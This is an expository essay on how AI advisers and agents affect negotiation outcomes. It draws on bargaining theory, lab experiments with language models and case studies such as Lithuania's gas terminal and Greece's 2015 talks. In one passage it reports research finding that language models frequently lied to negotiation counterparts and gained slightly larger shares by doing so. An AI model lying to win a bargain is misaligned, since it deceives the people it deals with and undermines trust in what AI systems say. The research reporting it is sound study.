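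For cars sold by dealers, the loss came to between $422 and $1,139 per negotiation. The buyer and seller would have had that much more to share if they had known each other's limits and traded whenever both could gain. This estimates the most that better information could recover, although some of it would go to the buyer.

Little of the loss is the kind that Myerson and Satterthwaite proved unavoidable. Larsen calculates that the best procedure for people who don't know each other's limits would lose only $9 to $59 per car. Most buyers valued the car far more than the seller did, so the two values were close in hardly any of the worthwhile sales. The rest of the loss may come from the rules of the haggling or from how people bargain, or the ideal procedure may be too complicated to use. An adviser could therefore recover some of it by improving the haggling, without learning anyone's limit.

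Larsen also estimates what dealers selling cars would gain from a take-it-or-leave-it offer, so we can roughly repeat the earlier comparison with real money. The last two rows of the table follow from his estimate of the total possible gains.

| Situation | Seller's average gain, low estimate | Seller's average gain, high estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Actual bargaining | $1,171 | $3,088 |
| Final offer without knowing the buyer's limit | $1,870 | $4,349 |
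| Both know both limits and split evenly | $1,221 | $2,523 |
| Final offer knowing the buyer's limit | $2,442 | $5,045 |

On the low estimate, sharing all the information and splitting the gains evenly would earn a seller only $50 more per negotiation. On the high estimate, it would cost her $565, because sellers already get more than half of the possible gains. Being able to make a final offer is worth much more to her, and most when she also knows the buyer's limit. The even split is an assumption, but the pattern is similar to the one in the uniform example. Even a seller who knows the buyer's limit exactly still needs a way to commit to her price.

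### How the other side can hide its limit

The simplest way for the buyer to hide his limit is to say little. Ausubel and Deneckere (1992), in *Bargaining and the Right to Remain Silent*, studied talks in which the two sides take turns making offers and only the buyer's limit is secret. Under assumptions much like those behind the Coase conjecture, they proved that when offers follow each other quickly enough, the buyer never makes a serious one. He waits for the seller to lower her price, because any serious offer would reveal something about his limit. Their examples suggest that the offers don't have to be very quick for this to happen.

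Silence doesn't hide what the owner's adviser can learn elsewhere, such as what the buyer paid for similar companies. If the buyer knows that she has discovered his limit while hers is still secret, the roles in Coase's argument are reversed. He is then tempted to improve his offer after each refusal, and in the same kind of equilibrium she would get nearly the whole surplus without binding herself to anything. This is an important exception to the lesson about commitment, but it holds only if he thinks her limit might be almost as high as his and earlier offers don't affect how she responds to new ones.

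A stronger defence is to send an agent with limited authority, like the purchasing agent in Schelling's example whose board can't meet for months. Even if the owner's adviser could read the agent's mind, it would find only the agent's limit. If that limit is 85 million, persuasion won't get the owner 95 million.

A buyer can set his agent's limit so that a seller skilled enough to discover it does worse than if she knew nothing about him. Suppose that in the uniform example the seller always discovers the limit and demands exactly that. The buyer is then in effect making the final offer himself when he sets the limit. His best choice is half his value, which gains him 1/12 on average and the seller only 1/24, or 0.042. She would have got 0.070 from sealed prices without knowing anything about him. The drawback for the buyer is that his agent has to walk away from many good deals, and the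 defence fails if the agent can telephone for permission to pay more.

Sealed bids replace the conversation with one written number from each side, so the adviser has no hesitation or change of tone to study. But somebody has to run the bidding fairly. Myerson and Satterthwaite show that a broker who cared only about his own profit would allow a sale only when the gap was at least 1/2, so 1 pair in 8 would trade instead of 9 in 32. Adding bidders also makes it less useful to read any one of them. Ausubel and colleagues report that in a sealed market with equal numbers of buyers and sellers, having ten times as many traders would cut the lost gains from trade to roughly a hundredth.

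Sealed bids only partly protect the buyer if the seller's adviser already knows his value from other sources. In Chatterjee and Samuelson's game, a seller who could work out an unsuspecting buyer's bid would ask for exactly that amount and gain about 0.10 on average, instead of 0.070, but she would gain 0.167 if she could also make him a final offer at his limit. If the buyer suspects that she can predict any number he writes, he does best to bid half his value, and her average gain is again 0.042.

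## What AI advice adds when a human must act on it

So far, the owner has usually done what her adviser recommended. Real clients ask for advice on only some decisions, and they soften demands that feel too bold. An adviser's value therefore depends partly on how much of its advice the client acts on. Researchers have begun to measure this by giving people the same language model in different roles.

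### One model in three roles

The Advisor, Coach and Delegate that Zhu and colleagues compared all ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Their 243 participants traded coloured chips online in groups of three, in a game that Qian, Zhu and colleagues had designed for an earlier study, *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2026).

Players start with ten chips of each colour. A green chip is worth 50 cents to everyone, but each player has private values for the other colours, drawn at random between 10 cents and $1. If a blue chip is worth 20 cents to one player and 90 cents to another, the first can swap it for the second's green chip, gaining 30 cents while the second gains 40. Each player proposes three swaps per game, and the other two decide separately whether to accept. If both accept, one of them, picked at random, makes the trade.

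Zhu and colleagues scored each group's total gain as a fraction of the most it could have gained if everyone had known everyone's values. Groups without AI had scored 0.537 in the earlier study. In the new study, each participant played three games, one with each kind of help, and chose on every turn whether to use it.

| Help available to the group | Estimated change in the group's score | Chance of a difference this large if the help did nothing | The same, corrected for making three comparisons |
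|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser | +0.006 | 89% | 100% |
| Coach | +0.026 | 51% | 100% |
| Delegate | +0.084 | 3% | 10% |

The adviser had no detectable effect. The delegate's effect looks substantial, but it wasn't statistically significant at the 5% level after the correction. Even so, when asked which kind of help they would choose for another game, 44% of participants picked the adviser and only 19% the delegate. Those who picked the adviser often did so because they wanted to stay in control.

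Given the margin of error, the adviser's true effect could have been anywhere between about −0.07 and +0.08, so the result doesn't prove that the advice was useless. The model was also only slightly better than people at this game. When it played all three seats in a simulation, it scored 0.595, which is 0.058 above the human groups. Even if people had followed every suggestion, the experiment would probably have been too small to detect the gain.

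### Where the advice went

People did not always ask for the AI's advice or follow it. In games with the adviser, they asked for help with 55% of their own offers and 29% of their replies to other people's. They sent its suggested offers unchanged 71% of the time, so only about 39% of their offers were the model's own. When they edited an offer, they made it smaller 49% of the time and larger 37% of the time. Unaided offers averaged about 10 chips, compared with 12 or 13 for offers made with AI help. Qian and colleagues had found that people liked swaps that looked fair, even when other swaps would have gained them more.

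The coach had even less influence. It commented only after a player had drafted a move, and just 30% of players then changed their offer. When deciding whether to accept someone else's offer, players kept their first decision 96% of the time.

Suppose an adviser could add 10 million to the price of the company if the owner followed its advice, and nothing if she didn't. If she followed it 39% of the time, it would add 3.9 million on average. A better adviser would add more when she followed its advice, but she might follow it less often, because its best suggestions may be the ones she finds strangest.

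Zhu and colleagues' figures only partly support their conclusion that this "human filter" explains why the delegate did better than the adviser. Accepted trades that people had proposed with the adviser's help produced an average joint gain of $3.20, almost as much as the delegate's $3.29. People also used the adviser for more of their offers than they did the delegate. The main difference was in the offers people made by hand, which produced $2.68 per accepted trade in the adviser games and $3.11 in the delegate games.

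One explanation is that the delegate's offers encouraged everyone else to trade more boldly. Another, which Zhu and colleagues also raise, is that the better bargainers chose to bargain for themselves when the alternative was to hand over control completely. Chance may have contributed too, since the delegate's estimated effect of 0.084 is larger than the model's entire advantage over people, even though participants used the delegate for fewer than half of their offers.

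The comparison with unaided groups has another weakness, because those groups came from the earlier study. Zhu and colleagues state that both studies paid a base of $10 plus a bonus, but Qian and colleagues report a base of $4 for a shorter session with two games instead of three. People who are paid differently may bargain differently, so comparisons among the three kinds of help are more reliable than comparisons of any of them with no help.

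### What a minute-long turn leaves out

The owner of the company would get advice under much better conditions than the participants did. Participants had 60 seconds for each proposal, and the model took more than 10 of those seconds to respond. Those using the adviser or the coach then had to read the suggestion and decide what to do with it, while the delegate acted on its own. Participants also weren't told that the model did better than people, so they had little reason to defer to it. Those who trusted AI more at the start used it more. An owner who has a day to answer each email, and whose adviser has a long record of good results, would probably follow more of the advice.

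The model is another limit. Gemini 2.5 Flash dates from mid-2025, and Zhu and colleagues chose it partly for speed, because the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro took over 40 seconds to answer. The game left room for stronger play. Qian and colleagues wrote a program that used each acceptance and refusal to update its estimate of the other players' values, then made the offer with the highest expected gain for itself. Groups made up only of these programs reached 74 to 80% of the maximum, even though they turned down many of each other's offers.

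The most important limit for the owner is that all three players in the experiment had the same help and were scored on their joint gain. The results bear on whether advice helps people find more good trades, but they can't show how much one side would gain from having an adviser when the other has none.

### Diplomacy players and nervous employees

Advice did more for players of Diplomacy, a board game in which seven people make alliances that nobody can enforce. In 2022 researchers at Meta introduced CICERO, an AI system that negotiated with people in writing and scored more than twice the human average over 40 anonymous online games. *Personalized Help for Optimizing Low-Skilled Users' Strategy* (Feng Gu and colleagues, 2025) reports a dozen games in which CICERO, adapted as an adviser, suggested moves and messages to novices and experienced players.

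Some of the advice allowed novices to compete with experienced players and sometimes beat them. Players could also benefit from advice they didn't follow, perhaps because it pointed them to a move they had overlooked. This is encouraging for the owner, because CICERO was far better than the people it advised, while the adviser in the chip game was only slightly better.

A dozen games is a small sample, though, and much of the help may have had little to do with negotiating. A Diplomacy player also has to decide where to send armies, and can follow advice on that without persuading anyone. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wichayaporn Wongkamjan and colleagues, 2024) found that CICERO won mainly through strategy and was weaker than people at deceiving and persuading. The nearest equivalent for the owner would be advice on what price to ask and when to wait, rather than on how to phrase the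 email.

An adviser might also help someone who knows what to ask for but is afraid to ask. Duddu, Min and colleagues built an AI coach called Trucey for conversations such as asking a difficult boss for time off (*Does AI Coaching Prepare us for Workplace Negotiations?*, 2025). Trucey gave advice and then played the boss so that people could rehearse. In an experiment, each of 267 participants used Trucey, used ChatGPT or read a negotiation handbook.

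Trucey reduced fear more than ChatGPT or the handbook did, although its advantage over ChatGPT was small. The handbook was easier to use than either AI system and made people feel more capable. In interviews, people said they liked having all of the guidance in one place where they could review it, while the AI's advice was long-winded and came in pieces. Duddu and colleagues measured how ready people felt, not what they later obtained, so we can't tell whether less fear would have led to better terms. If fear makes the owner accept the first reasonable offer, a rehearsal could help her more than a cleverer plan she is too nervous to carry out.

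### When the model bargains for itself

Experiments in which AI systems negotiate directly give a rough idea of how good their advice could be if a client followed all of it. *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5 against students who were finishing a negotiation course at an elite American business school. GPT-5 and the students exchanged written messages for up to six rounds.

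In the first exercise, students with a term of training were selling a property to GPT-5, and price was the only issue. Across 68 completed deals, GPT-5 had a clear advantage, getting 60.3% of the surplus, but the students still got 39.7%. If the company's buyer did as well as GPT-5, he would pay about 75.9 million instead of 80 million.

The second exercise was a job offer with seven issues, and the students had just had lessons on how to trade one issue against another. GPT-5 had extra prompts that made it track the other side's preferences and plan ahead. The students got 53.8% of the surplus across 40 completed deals, which could easily differ from an even split by chance. The two exercises differed in too many ways to show whether the lessons closed the gap, but that is a plausible explanation. If so, ordinary training can protect people from much of a strong model's advantage.

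Zhu, Cui and colleagues also had pairs negotiate a similar job offer and measured how much of the possible joint gain they found. Pairs of students found 87% on average, and two copies of GPT-5 found 96%. Two copies of Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model that advised people in the chip game, found only 75%, significantly less than the students, so without special prompts it was a poor guide to this kind of bargaining. GPT-5 would have given better advice, but students who already find 87% can gain little more from it.

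A client wouldn't necessarily send everything that a model would send on its own behalf, and her editing removes some bad ideas as well as good ones. When models bargained with each other in *PieArena*, many of them lied, with measured lie rates of about 34% for GPT-5.2 and 40% for Gemini 3 Pro. Zhu, Cui and colleagues found that models that lied more than their opponents tended to get slightly larger shares. But an owner who has to sign a letter about an imaginary rival bidder risks a lawsuit, so she might reasonably delete the claim.

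*Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) compared models on a much larger scale. Five models from 2025 negotiated over 600 ordinary products in every combination of buyer and seller, for a total of 15,000 negotiations. Each side knew only its own price limit. In a third of the cases, the seller's limit was above the buyer's, so the right result was no deal.

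OpenAI's o3 did best in both roles. When a worthwhile deal was possible and the two sides reached one, it got an average of 77% of the surplus as a seller and 47% as a buyer across its opponents. Sellers had an advantage because they named the first price. As a seller, o3 opened at about three times its own limit, while the others opened at about twice theirs, and it then made larger concessions than they did. It still reached a deal in about 96% of its talks. The weakest buyer, Gemini 2.5 Flash, made the largest concessions of any buyer and got 24% of the surplus, yet it failed to reach a deal more often than the other buyers.

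This suggests that skill can raise a seller's share without lowering the chance of a sale, at least against these opponents. The method is simple enough for an adviser to pass on, although the chip game suggests that many clients would open with a lower demand than advised, and in some sales they would be right to. If the owner asked for three times her limit, or 180 million, a buyer who can read the company's accounts might stop replying.

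The results are more worrying when no price was acceptable to both sides. In those cases, o3 as the buyer got GPT-4.1 to sell below its reservation price 11.5% of the time, and Gemini 2.5 Flash 9.5% of the time. When o3 sold to another copy of itself, it never went below its reservation price. A strong negotiator can therefore push a weak one into a deal that is worse than no deal. An adviser could protect its client from this just by comparing each offer with her reservation price before she replied.

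### Changing an opinion and changing a price

A superhuman adviser might help most with persuasion. In Hackenburg and colleagues' 2026 experiments, AI already beat elite debaters and professional fundraisers at persuasion, a task close to negotiation. Persuasive writing is also easy for a client to use, because she can paste it into an email.

But people in those experiments had little to lose by giving way, while the company's buyer loses a million for every million he adds to the price. He knows this, and also that the owner would argue for a higher price whether or not she deserved one.

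Persuasion can achieve more when the buyer is unsure of the facts. Suppose he values the company at 100 million, but his estimate depends on how well a new product will sell. If the seller's adviser writes a case for the product that raises his estimate to 104 million, his reservation price rises by 4 million. If the two sides split the gains from the sale evenly, the company sells for 2 million more. But the buyer can ask his own adviser to check the forecast, whereas a donor usually hears only one side.

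### When both sides have an adviser

The legal scholar Eidenmüller (2024), in *Game Over*, considered what would happen if AI made both sides of a negotiation better informed. Algorithms would work out people's interests from their behaviour, check their claims about other offers and perhaps detect lies from their faces. Each side would then see clearly the range of prices that both could accept. He thought that with less to hide and lower negotiating costs, "quick and predictable" agreement in the middle of that range could become normal. An equal split would be the obvious place to settle, since neither side can have the gains without the other.

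The owner and the buyer would then agree on a price of about 80 million after a very short conversation. An adviser on each side would save time and prevent a breakdown, but would hardly move the price from an even split. Each would still need an adviser, just as each needs a lawyer, because a side without one would do worse.

Eidenmüller expects AI to favour large businesses eventually, because they can afford specialised systems and have the data and staff to train them, while most people will have a free chatbot. He argues that the better-informed side could take nearly all of the surplus by offering the other slightly more than its alternative is worth. It would also need to make a believable final offer, which a large company with many suppliers can often do.

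His main example is a trial that Walmart began in 2022, in which a chatbot from the firm Pactum negotiated with 89 suppliers over their existing terms. It asked for discounts or more time to pay, and offered concessions such as longer notice before Walmart could end a contract. Suppliers chose from a fixed menu. The chatbot reached agreement with 64% of those who took part, and Walmart reported average savings of 1.5%. That is a modest result for a buyer with so much power over its suppliers, though the system was early and could only offer what its script contained.

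The model tournament shows what unequal systems can do when the limits stay hidden. The last column applies each seller's share to the company's zone of 60 to 100 million.

| Seller's model | Buyer's model | Seller's share | Equivalent price for the company (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 88.4% | 95.4 |
| o3 | o3 | 67.7% | 87.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-V3 | 51.5% | 80.6 |
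| DeepSeek-V3 | o3 | 38.2% | 75.3 |

If the owner uses o3, a buyer who also uses o3 would pay 8.3 million less than one who uses Gemini 2.5 Flash. Both models were on sale at the same time in 2025, so the gap comes from which one the buyer chose, not from one side lacking AI. The prices are only illustrative, because Bergemann and colleagues studied cheaper goods and let the models act without a human in between. The prices also leave out talks that ended without a deal.

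Two copies of o3, the strongest model, didn't split the surplus evenly either. The seller got about two thirds of it, probably because it named the first price and o3 made unusually good use of that. Equally skilled advisers therefore aren't enough to produce an even split, and whoever set the order of the offers could still decide who got the better price. This result doesn't refute Eidenmüller's forecast, which depends on both sides being able to see the whole range.

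Eidenmüller warns that if both sides had perfect information, they would compete mainly over the bargaining range itself, and the winners would be those who could find better alternatives for themselves or make the other side's worse. He expects large firms with market power to be best at both, so in his account an AI system is most valuable to those who already have the stronger position.

### How people treat a counterpart they think is an AI

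All of this assumes that the other side responds to the offers and not to who or what makes them. In *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026) tested that assumption with 2,234 people in the United States. Groups of three divided 12 points over ten rounds, and any two players could agree on a division and leave the third with nothing. The screen described each opponent as human or AI, but every player was human, so any difference in how people treated "human" and "AI" opponents came from the label.

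In groups with both labels, players described as AI earned about 18% less per round than those described as human. When a player described as human faced one opponent of each kind, the opening proposal gave the "human" opponent 3.3 points on average and the "AI" opponent 2.4. A player with the AI label had a place in the round's final deal 83.5% of the time, and a player with the human label 88.2% of the time, but most of what the "AI" players lost came from smaller payoffs in the deals they did join.

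When Godazgar and colleagues told some groups that the AI players were acting for humans, the gap hardly changed. If the owner's gain of 20 million fell by the same 18%, she would lose 3.6 million, which could cancel much of what she gained by using a good system. But the sale has only one buyer, so he can't punish her by making a deal with somebody else, and with so much money at stake he might care less about whether he is bargaining with an AI.

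In *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?* (Fu, Hanaki and Wang, 2026), people in a laboratory in Osaka bargained with either a real AI agent based on GPT or another person over how to divide 100 points. The two sides took turns making offers, up to three in all. People offered more to other people than to the AI. When the AI's earnings might go to another participant, they didn't offer it more, but they were more willing to accept unfair offers from it, and the two sides agreed sooner.

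Some reactions favour the AI. Fu and colleagues cite an experiment by Shen and Jin in which consumers made smaller adjustments in their counteroffers to algorithms than to people, because they thought an algorithm's offers were more accurate and better informed. A buyer might similarly take an asking price more seriously if he knew a respected system had worked it out. The benefit of mentioning the AI may depend on whether he sees it as an expert on prices or as an opponent he doesn't need to be fair to.

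In these experiments, the AI makes the offers. An owner who only takes advice still deals with the buyer in person, and she can decide whether to mention her adviser. That may be an advantage of advice over delegation. Zhu and colleagues hid all use of AI from the other players in the chip game, and warn that the delegate's benefits might disappear if people knew.

The penalty may also shrink as AI becomes common. In Godazgar and colleagues' experiment, the gap between the labels was 22 pence per round in groups with two "humans" and one "AI", but 12 pence in groups with one "human" and two "AIs". Groups in which everyone had the AI label earned 77 pence per player, almost as much as the 81 pence in groups in which everyone had the human label.

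## Whether advice can change the alternatives themselves

The limit on what skill can win came from treating the two reservation prices as fixed, at 60 and 100 million. But Eidenmüller expected well-informed negotiators to compete mainly over those prices, and an adviser can suggest ways to change them. It might tell the owner to find another bidder, or to make refusal worse for the buyer. Such advice could be worth far more than a better opening offer, but it also demands more of the client, who may have to spend money, wait for years or do something unpleasant.

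### Choosing a threat before bargaining begins

Nash's 1950 model took the disagreement point as given. His 1953 paper, *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, let the two sides choose it. *Bargaining, Reputation, and Equilibrium Selection in Repeated Games with Contracts* (Abreu and Pearce, 2007) describes the 1953 game in two stages. First, each side independently picks a threat, which is what it will do if there is no deal, and the two threats together determine the disagreement point. The sides then reach the deal that Nash's 1950 rule gives for that point.

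If both sides care only about money, they split whatever the deal adds evenly. Write V for the total value with a deal, and D1 and D2 for what the seller and the buyer would have without one. The seller ends up with

D1 + (V − D1 − D2) / 2 = (V + D1 − D2) / 2.

Her result depends on the difference between D1 and D2, so a threat that would hurt her is still worth making if it would hurt the buyer more.

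In the sale of the company, V is 100 million, D1 is 60 million and D2 is zero, so the seller gets 80 million. Suppose she could threaten to start a price war in a market where the two firms compete, which would cost her 4 million and the buyer 14 million. That threat raises the price by half the difference between the two costs, to 85 million. The buyer might threaten to hire away her engineers, which would cost him 3 million and her 11 million. That threat lowers the price by 4 million.

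| | Buyer makes no threat | Buyer threatens to hire her engineers |
|---|---|---|
| Owner makes no threat | 80 | 76 |
| Owner threatens a price war | 85 | 81 |

Each side does better by making its threat, whatever the other does. In the model they then agree, so neither carries out its threat. If the talks failed and both sides carried out their threats, together they would be 32 million worse off than if they had simply parted.

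The threats also widen the zone. With both in place, the owner would accept anything above 45 million, and the buyer would pay up to 117 million. The company is still worth only 100 million to him, but he would pay up to 17 million more to avoid the damage. The surplus has grown from 40 to 72 million only because failing to agree would now hurt both sides more. A perfect negotiator could now in principle add 36 million to the price of 81 million, compared with the 20 million she could have added to a price of 80 million before the threats.

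Nash assumed that each side would have to carry out its threat. A real buyer might doubt that the owner would start a price war after the talks had collapsed, since it would cost her 4 million and gain her nothing. Abreu and Pearce, in *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats*, argue that enforcing threats is much less of a problem when the two sides deal with each other over a long period, because each can act on its threat while the talks continue.

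Abreu and Pearce worked out such a case in 2007. Two equally patient sides choose an action and a demand in every round, collect the payoffs from their actions as they go, and can sign a binding contract at any time. If both sides are certain to be rational, the theory allows almost any efficient split. Abreu and Pearce add a small chance that either side is one of many stubborn types. As that chance shrinks to zero, the outcome approaches Nash's solution with threats. A rational side can secure almost its full Nash payoff by demanding exactly that payoff, refusing anything less, and keeping up Nash's recommended threat until the other side gives in.

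An adviser could do this calculation well, and might think of threats the owner never would. But the owner still needs a business that can fight a price war, and she has to pay for it every month until the buyer gives in. Some of the most effective threats would also be illegal.

### Moves away from the table

Practitioners reached a similar conclusion without the mathematics. In *3-d Negotiation*, Lax and Sebenius (2006) added a third kind of work, "setup", to tactics at the table and the design of the deal. The Program on Negotiation's *David Lax & James Sebenius* describes setup as approaching the right parties in the right order, about the right interests, with the right expectations and consequences if they walk away. Sebenius writes in *3-D Negotiation Strategy* that a negotiator who reads people well and frames her arguments cleverly can still do badly at the wrong table.

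One of their cases began in 1999, when an association of 72 shipping lines and terminal operators wanted the dockworkers' union to accept new information technology in American West Coast ports. The union feared for its members' jobs and, according to Ivey Business Journal, could slow or stop trade through those ports. The employers made little progress. Before the next contract talks, in 2002, they enlisted retailers who depended on the ports and took their case to the federal government. When work slowed that autumn, the employers locked the dockworkers out. After about ten days, President George W. Bush obtained a court order reopening the ports, and in November the union accepted the technology in return for job guarantees and better pensions.

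The employers' arguments for the technology had hardly changed since 1999, but different parties would now suffer from a stoppage and step in to end it. The case is limited evidence, because Lax and Sebenius teach this approach and had good reason to choose an example where it worked. To succeed, the employers also had to absorb losses from the lockout and make concessions in the contract.

Sometimes changing what the other side believes is enough. *Power of Alternatives or the Limits to Negotiation* (Lax and Sebenius, 1985) examines alternatives as the parties perceive them, which may differ from the alternatives they have. If the company's owner already has a rival bid of 85 million that the buyer doesn't know about, an adviser can help her prove it to him in an afternoon. Finding a new bidder takes much longer and may cost more than it brings in.

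In *Investment in Outside Options as Opportunistic Behavior*, Morita and Servátka (2018) tested whether alternatives are worth buying. They paired students in New Zealand as buyers and sellers. The seller could spend 10 tokens on an outside option before the buyer made a final offer on how to divide 100 tokens. If everyone were selfish, the buyer would offer nothing to a seller without an option and exactly the option's value to a seller with one.

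| Value of the option | Sellers who bought it | Average offer if the seller had it | Average offer if the seller didn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 44% | 39.7 | 37.9 |
| 35 | 57% | 43.9 | 38.1 |
| 65 | 84% | 56.2 | 45.1 |

The two weaker options raised offers by less than the 10 tokens they cost. The strongest was worth buying, partly because a seller who received a poor offer could leave with 65. By a rough calculation from the results, the net gain was about 9 tokens, far below the 55 that the prediction for selfish players implies. A third of the sellers who bought this option left, which wasted 35 tokens each time.

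Buyers may have resented sellers who chose to buy an outside option. In a follow-up in Sydney, buyers offered 64.8 tokens on average when a computer had randomly given the seller an outside option of 65, but 58.1 when the seller had chosen to buy it. Morita and Servátka suggest that such reactions could be weaker between managers who act for their firms. A company's buyer probably expects the owner to look for other bids and would hardly be insulted.

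### Lithuania's floating gas terminal

Lithuania is a much larger test case. Until the end of 2014 it bought all its gas from Gazprom, Russia's state-controlled supplier. *Russia-Lithuania* (2014), an analysis by the Warsaw research institute OSW, cites Lithuanian sources who put the price at about 15% above the European average for Russian gas. For years Gazprom wouldn't discuss a reduction, and Lithuania's only alternative to paying was to do without gas.

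A better adviser could have helped as early as 2004. That year the government sold Gazprom 37.1% of the national gas company, Lietuvos Dujos, for about half what a German investor paid for a similar stake, expecting a fair and stable price formula in return. But the sale also gave Gazprom seats on the board of its own customer, and Lietuvos Dujos later accepted a change to the formula without consulting the government. A careful lawyer could have seen that danger in the contract, and a superhuman adviser almost certainly would have.

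Getting out of the arrangement took much longer than negotiating it. According to the European Commission's *State aid SA.36740 (2013/NN)* (2013), parliament decided on a terminal for liquefied natural gas in 2007. The government appointed a developer in July 2010, gave final approval in February 2012 and planned to open the terminal in December 2014. Creating a second source of gas therefore took almost eight years from the first decision and more than four from the appointment. The terminal was a ship, which the developer leased from a Norwegian company for ten years with an option to buy.

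The Commission put the infrastructure costs at €508 million in present value, before running costs. The Moscow Times reported an estimate of €200 million in *Lithuania Says US Gas Cheaper Than Gazprom's* (2011), though the two figures may not cover the same things. To pay for the infrastructure, the state planned to guarantee €116 million in loans and put a levy on users of the gas network. It also required certain electricity and heat producers to buy 0.54 billion cubic metres a year through the terminal for up to ten years, the minimum needed to keep it running. The Lithuanian Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2014) reported a five-year contract with Norway's Statoil for that amount, about a fifth of national demand.

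Gazprom agreed to a lower price before the ship arrived. Lietuvos Dujos announced a "significant reduction" on 8 May 2014 but gave no figures, according to Interfax's *Lietuvos Dujos, Gazprom agree gas price cut* (2014). Jegelevicius, in *Lithuanian Gas*, gives unofficial prices of $488 per thousand cubic metres before and $370 after, a cut of 24%. The prime minister put the cut at 21 to 23%, according to Expatica's *Lithuania, Gazprom agree significant price cut*. The starting price is not certain, though. TASS's *Lithuania’s Lietuvos Dujos agrees on lower gas price with Gazprom* (2014) gives an average of $425.9 for the Baltic states in early 2014, and a drop from that to $370 would be a cut of only 13%.

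The terminal probably helped. 15min's *Lithuanian Government* (2012) records that Prime Minister Andrius Kubilius predicted in April 2012 that it would force Gazprom to lower its price. The size of the cut also roughly fits the outside option principle. In 2011 the energy minister said an American supplier had offered gas at least 25% cheaper than Gazprom's. But that was a politician's description of an offer, and gas prices had changed by the time of the cut.

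Gazprom had other reasons to settle. Lithuania was seeking €1.45 billion in compensation from it through arbitration in Stockholm, and the European Commission was investigating its conduct. OSW reports that about two thirds of the reduction was compensation for past overcharging, which is better explained by a legal dispute than by a new competitor. Gazprom had also made concessions to large buyers elsewhere, such as E.ON in 2012 and Italy's Eni in May 2014. Natural Gas World's *Standing Up to Gazprom* asked whether Lithuania had promised to drop the arbitration. It evidently hadn't, because the case continued until the arbitrators rejected the claim in 2016, but in 2014 Gazprom couldn't be sure that it would win.

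The discount alone would have taken between five and ten years to cover the cost of the terminal's infrastructure, which was nearly $700 million at the exchange rate of the time. Lietuvos Dujos supplied about 40% of a market of 3 billion cubic metres, so a cut of $118 per thousand cubic metres would save its customers about $140 million a year. A cut measured from the Baltic average would save them under $70 million. These figures leave out any savings for other customers and the value of no longer depending on Russia, which was a large part of the reason for building the terminal.

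The terminal could change the price of gas even while Lithuania made little use of the terminal. The Moscow Times article *Lithuania Considers LNG Exports as Russian Gas Prices Drop* reported that the operator was considering sending gas abroad again in summer. Competition also seems to have helped lower the new supplier's price. MarineLink's *Statoil's LNG Price for Lithuania to Fall by a Third* describes a later revision of the Norwegian contract that cut the price from about €27–30 per megawatt-hour to an estimated €16–20.

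A superhuman adviser might have recommended the terminal in 2004, suggested a leased ship from the start and negotiated a lower rent. Starting six years earlier could have been worth several hundred million dollars. But by 2012 everyone involved understood the strategy, and the prime minister was describing it in public. Lithuania then needed a law, a levy, loan guarantees, a dredged harbour and a ship from a Korean yard.

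### Greece in 2015

In January 2015 Greek voters elected the left-wing Syriza party, which had promised to end the austerity attached to the country's rescue loans. The new government had five months to negotiate and no other lender. Its finance minister, Yanis Varoufakis, was an economist who had co-written a textbook on game theory. In *No Time for Games in Europe*, a New York Times article that February, he denied that he was bluffing and argued that game theory takes the players' motives as given, while he wanted to change them.

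The loan programme was due to expire at the end of February. Early that month the European Central Bank (ECB) stopped accepting Greek government bonds as ordinary collateral, so Greek banks came to rely on emergency loans that the ECB could limit. On 20 February the eurozone's finance ministers agreed to extend the programme by four months. Greece committed to repay its creditors in full and on time and to make no unilateral changes to reforms. In return, the lenders agreed to consider the state of the economy when setting the budget target for 2015. They held back further money until Greece had satisfied them on reforms.

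The delay did far more harm to Greece than to its creditors. Households and firms withdrew almost a quarter of their deposits between December and June, according to Bank of Greece figures. In Rubinstein's terms, Greece had visibly become the impatient side.

On 27 June Prime Minister Alexis Tsipras called a referendum on the creditors' latest terms, and the finance ministers refused to extend the programme long enough to cover the vote. The next day the ECB stopped increasing its emergency loans. The government closed the banks, limited cash withdrawals to €60 a day and missed a payment of about €1.5 billion to the International Monetary Fund. On 5 July, 61% of voters rejected the terms. Varoufakis resigned the following morning, and a week later Tsipras accepted a new programme of up to €86 billion.

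In their July statement, the eurozone's leaders required Greece's parliament to pass tax and pension changes within days. Greece also had to place state assets in a fund meant to raise €50 billion. The leaders ruled out any cut in the face value of the debt but left open easier repayment terms. The banks reopened on 20 July, after being closed for three weeks.

The budget targets were better for Greece than the headlines implied. The old programme had required a 2016 budget surplus, before interest payments, of 4.5% of national income. The creditors' June offer lowered this to 2%, and the final agreement in August lowered it to 0.5%. The first reduction was worth about €4 billion in a year, and firm bargaining may have contributed to it. But the economy had also weakened, particularly by August, so the creditors might have had to lower the targets anyway.

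Varoufakis blames the defeat on his own side's loss of nerve. In *Adults in the Room* (2017), he writes that he had prepared a deterrent. If the ECB forced the banks to close, Greece would write down about €27 billion of its bonds that the ECB held and start a parallel payments system based on people's tax accounts. He believed the write-down would endanger the ECB's wider bond-buying, which was already under legal challenge in Germany, and that threatening it would push the creditors to make a deal. By his account, Tsipras had agreed to this plan but abandoned it when the time came to use it.

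His critics think the confrontation did enormous damage. Klaus Regling, who ran the eurozone's rescue fund, later put the cost at about €100 billion, and Yannis Stournaras, the governor of the Bank of Greece, put it at €86 billion. These estimates depend heavily on how well Greece would otherwise have done. The European Commission had forecast growth of 2.9% for 2015, and output instead shrank slightly. But the forecast might have been wrong even without the confrontation.

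The critics have a stronger case about the threat. Most Greeks wanted to keep the euro, so a government that risked losing it might not have survived. The creditors were also less exposed than in 2010, because private banks had got rid of most of their Greek debt and the eurozone had since set up a rescue fund. On 10 July the German finance ministry circulated a paper suggesting that Greece could leave the euro for five years. Varoufakis's plan was a threat of the kind Nash described, since it would have made failure to agree worse for the creditors. Nobody can know whether it would have worked, but Greece would have faced the consequences with its banks shut.

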